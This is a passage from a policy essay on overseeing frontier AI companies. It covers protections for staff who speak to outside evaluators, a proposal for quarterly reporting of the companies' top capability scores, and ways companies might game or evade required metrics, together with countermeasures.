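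Evaluators also need staff who feel free to talk to them. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, says that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, colleagues who fear the same treatment may tell evaluators less, which would make the access promised in a contract less useful. Toner and colleagues recommend whistleblower protections designed for AI employees, because most existing ones cover only illegal conduct and a dangerous practice may be legal.

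### Reports on a fixed calendar

Embedded evaluators can look into almost anything, but their findings are hard to compare across companies. Ajeya Cotra proposes narrower, more regular reporting. As Mogensen and Stockton describe it, each company would publish its highest internal score on important abilities, such as hacking and software engineering, on fixed dates, perhaps every three months. The score would cover unreleased models.

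Quarterly reporting would make it harder for a company to keep a much stronger model secret. At present, outsiders might learn of such a model only once its effects are already large. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 8 in a year. A quarterly report would still be somewhat out of date, but much less so than an annual one.

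The highest of several scores is often partly due to luck, so the company should retest the top-scoring model on new questions. The reported figures would still be benchmark scores, which don't measure how much a hidden model is speeding up research. Cotra accepts that limit, and also wants companies to run randomised trials when they introduce AI tools to their own staff.

A government agency could collect the scores confidentially, but Cotra thinks a small agency with few technical staff would struggle to interpret them quickly or raise a credible alarm. She asks people to imagine governments trying to contain COVID-19 when only they could see the data on its spread. The comparison is strongest for broad measures of ability and weaker for security faults, whose details could help attackers.

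No large developer appears to have adopted the full proposal, although some have begun to publish related figures. After signing with its assessors, OpenAI released data on its models' perplexity over time, as Mowshowitz notes. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a falling figure shows progress without depending on a particular set of questions. The release was voluntary, and OpenAI could choose not to update the data.

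### Gaming a required measure

Once a law or an agreement requires companies to report a figure, they have a reason to raise or lower the figure itself, depending on which helps them. A company looking for investors would want a high score on software engineering. If a high hacking score brought new legal duties, the same company might test its model with weak tools or allow it only one attempt to keep the score low. A company that had to report how much of its AI-written code people review could ask staff to approve changes without reading them.

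Outside testers can prevent some of this by running the tests themselves on questions the company hasn't seen. An embedded evaluator could also compare a reported score with the results the company's own researchers rely on. Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics with different weaknesses. For example, if staff approved code without reading it, the reported share of reviewed code would still be high, but records of how researchers spend their time would show almost no reviewing, and more defects would probably get through.

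Companies could also respond by reporting as little or as vaguely as possible. Dai and colleagues faced a similar problem, because their language models could have protected their averages by proposing questions too vague to resolve. The researchers scored every such question as zero instead of leaving it out. A tracker could likewise show a missing figure as a failure to report, so that a company gained nothing by leaving out a bad result.

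The UN's experience suggests that a required list of indicators causes milder problems even when nobody cheats. IAEG-SDGs found that pressure to report often led countries to put volume and compliance ahead of quality and usefulness. The group now favours a smaller core of indicators, but warns that countries allowed to report selectively could avoid subjects they do badly on. A short compulsory list would meet both concerns better than a long one or letting countries choose what to report.

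Any compulsory list of metrics will become outdated, and Toner and colleagues worry that a law could keep outdated metrics in place. The law could specify the question, such as how much of its agents' activity a company monitors, and let a regulator change how companies measure it. The regulator would have to run the old and new measures together for a while, or a company might appear to improve only because the definition changed. The regulator could still make informal requests about topics that nobody yet knows how to measure.
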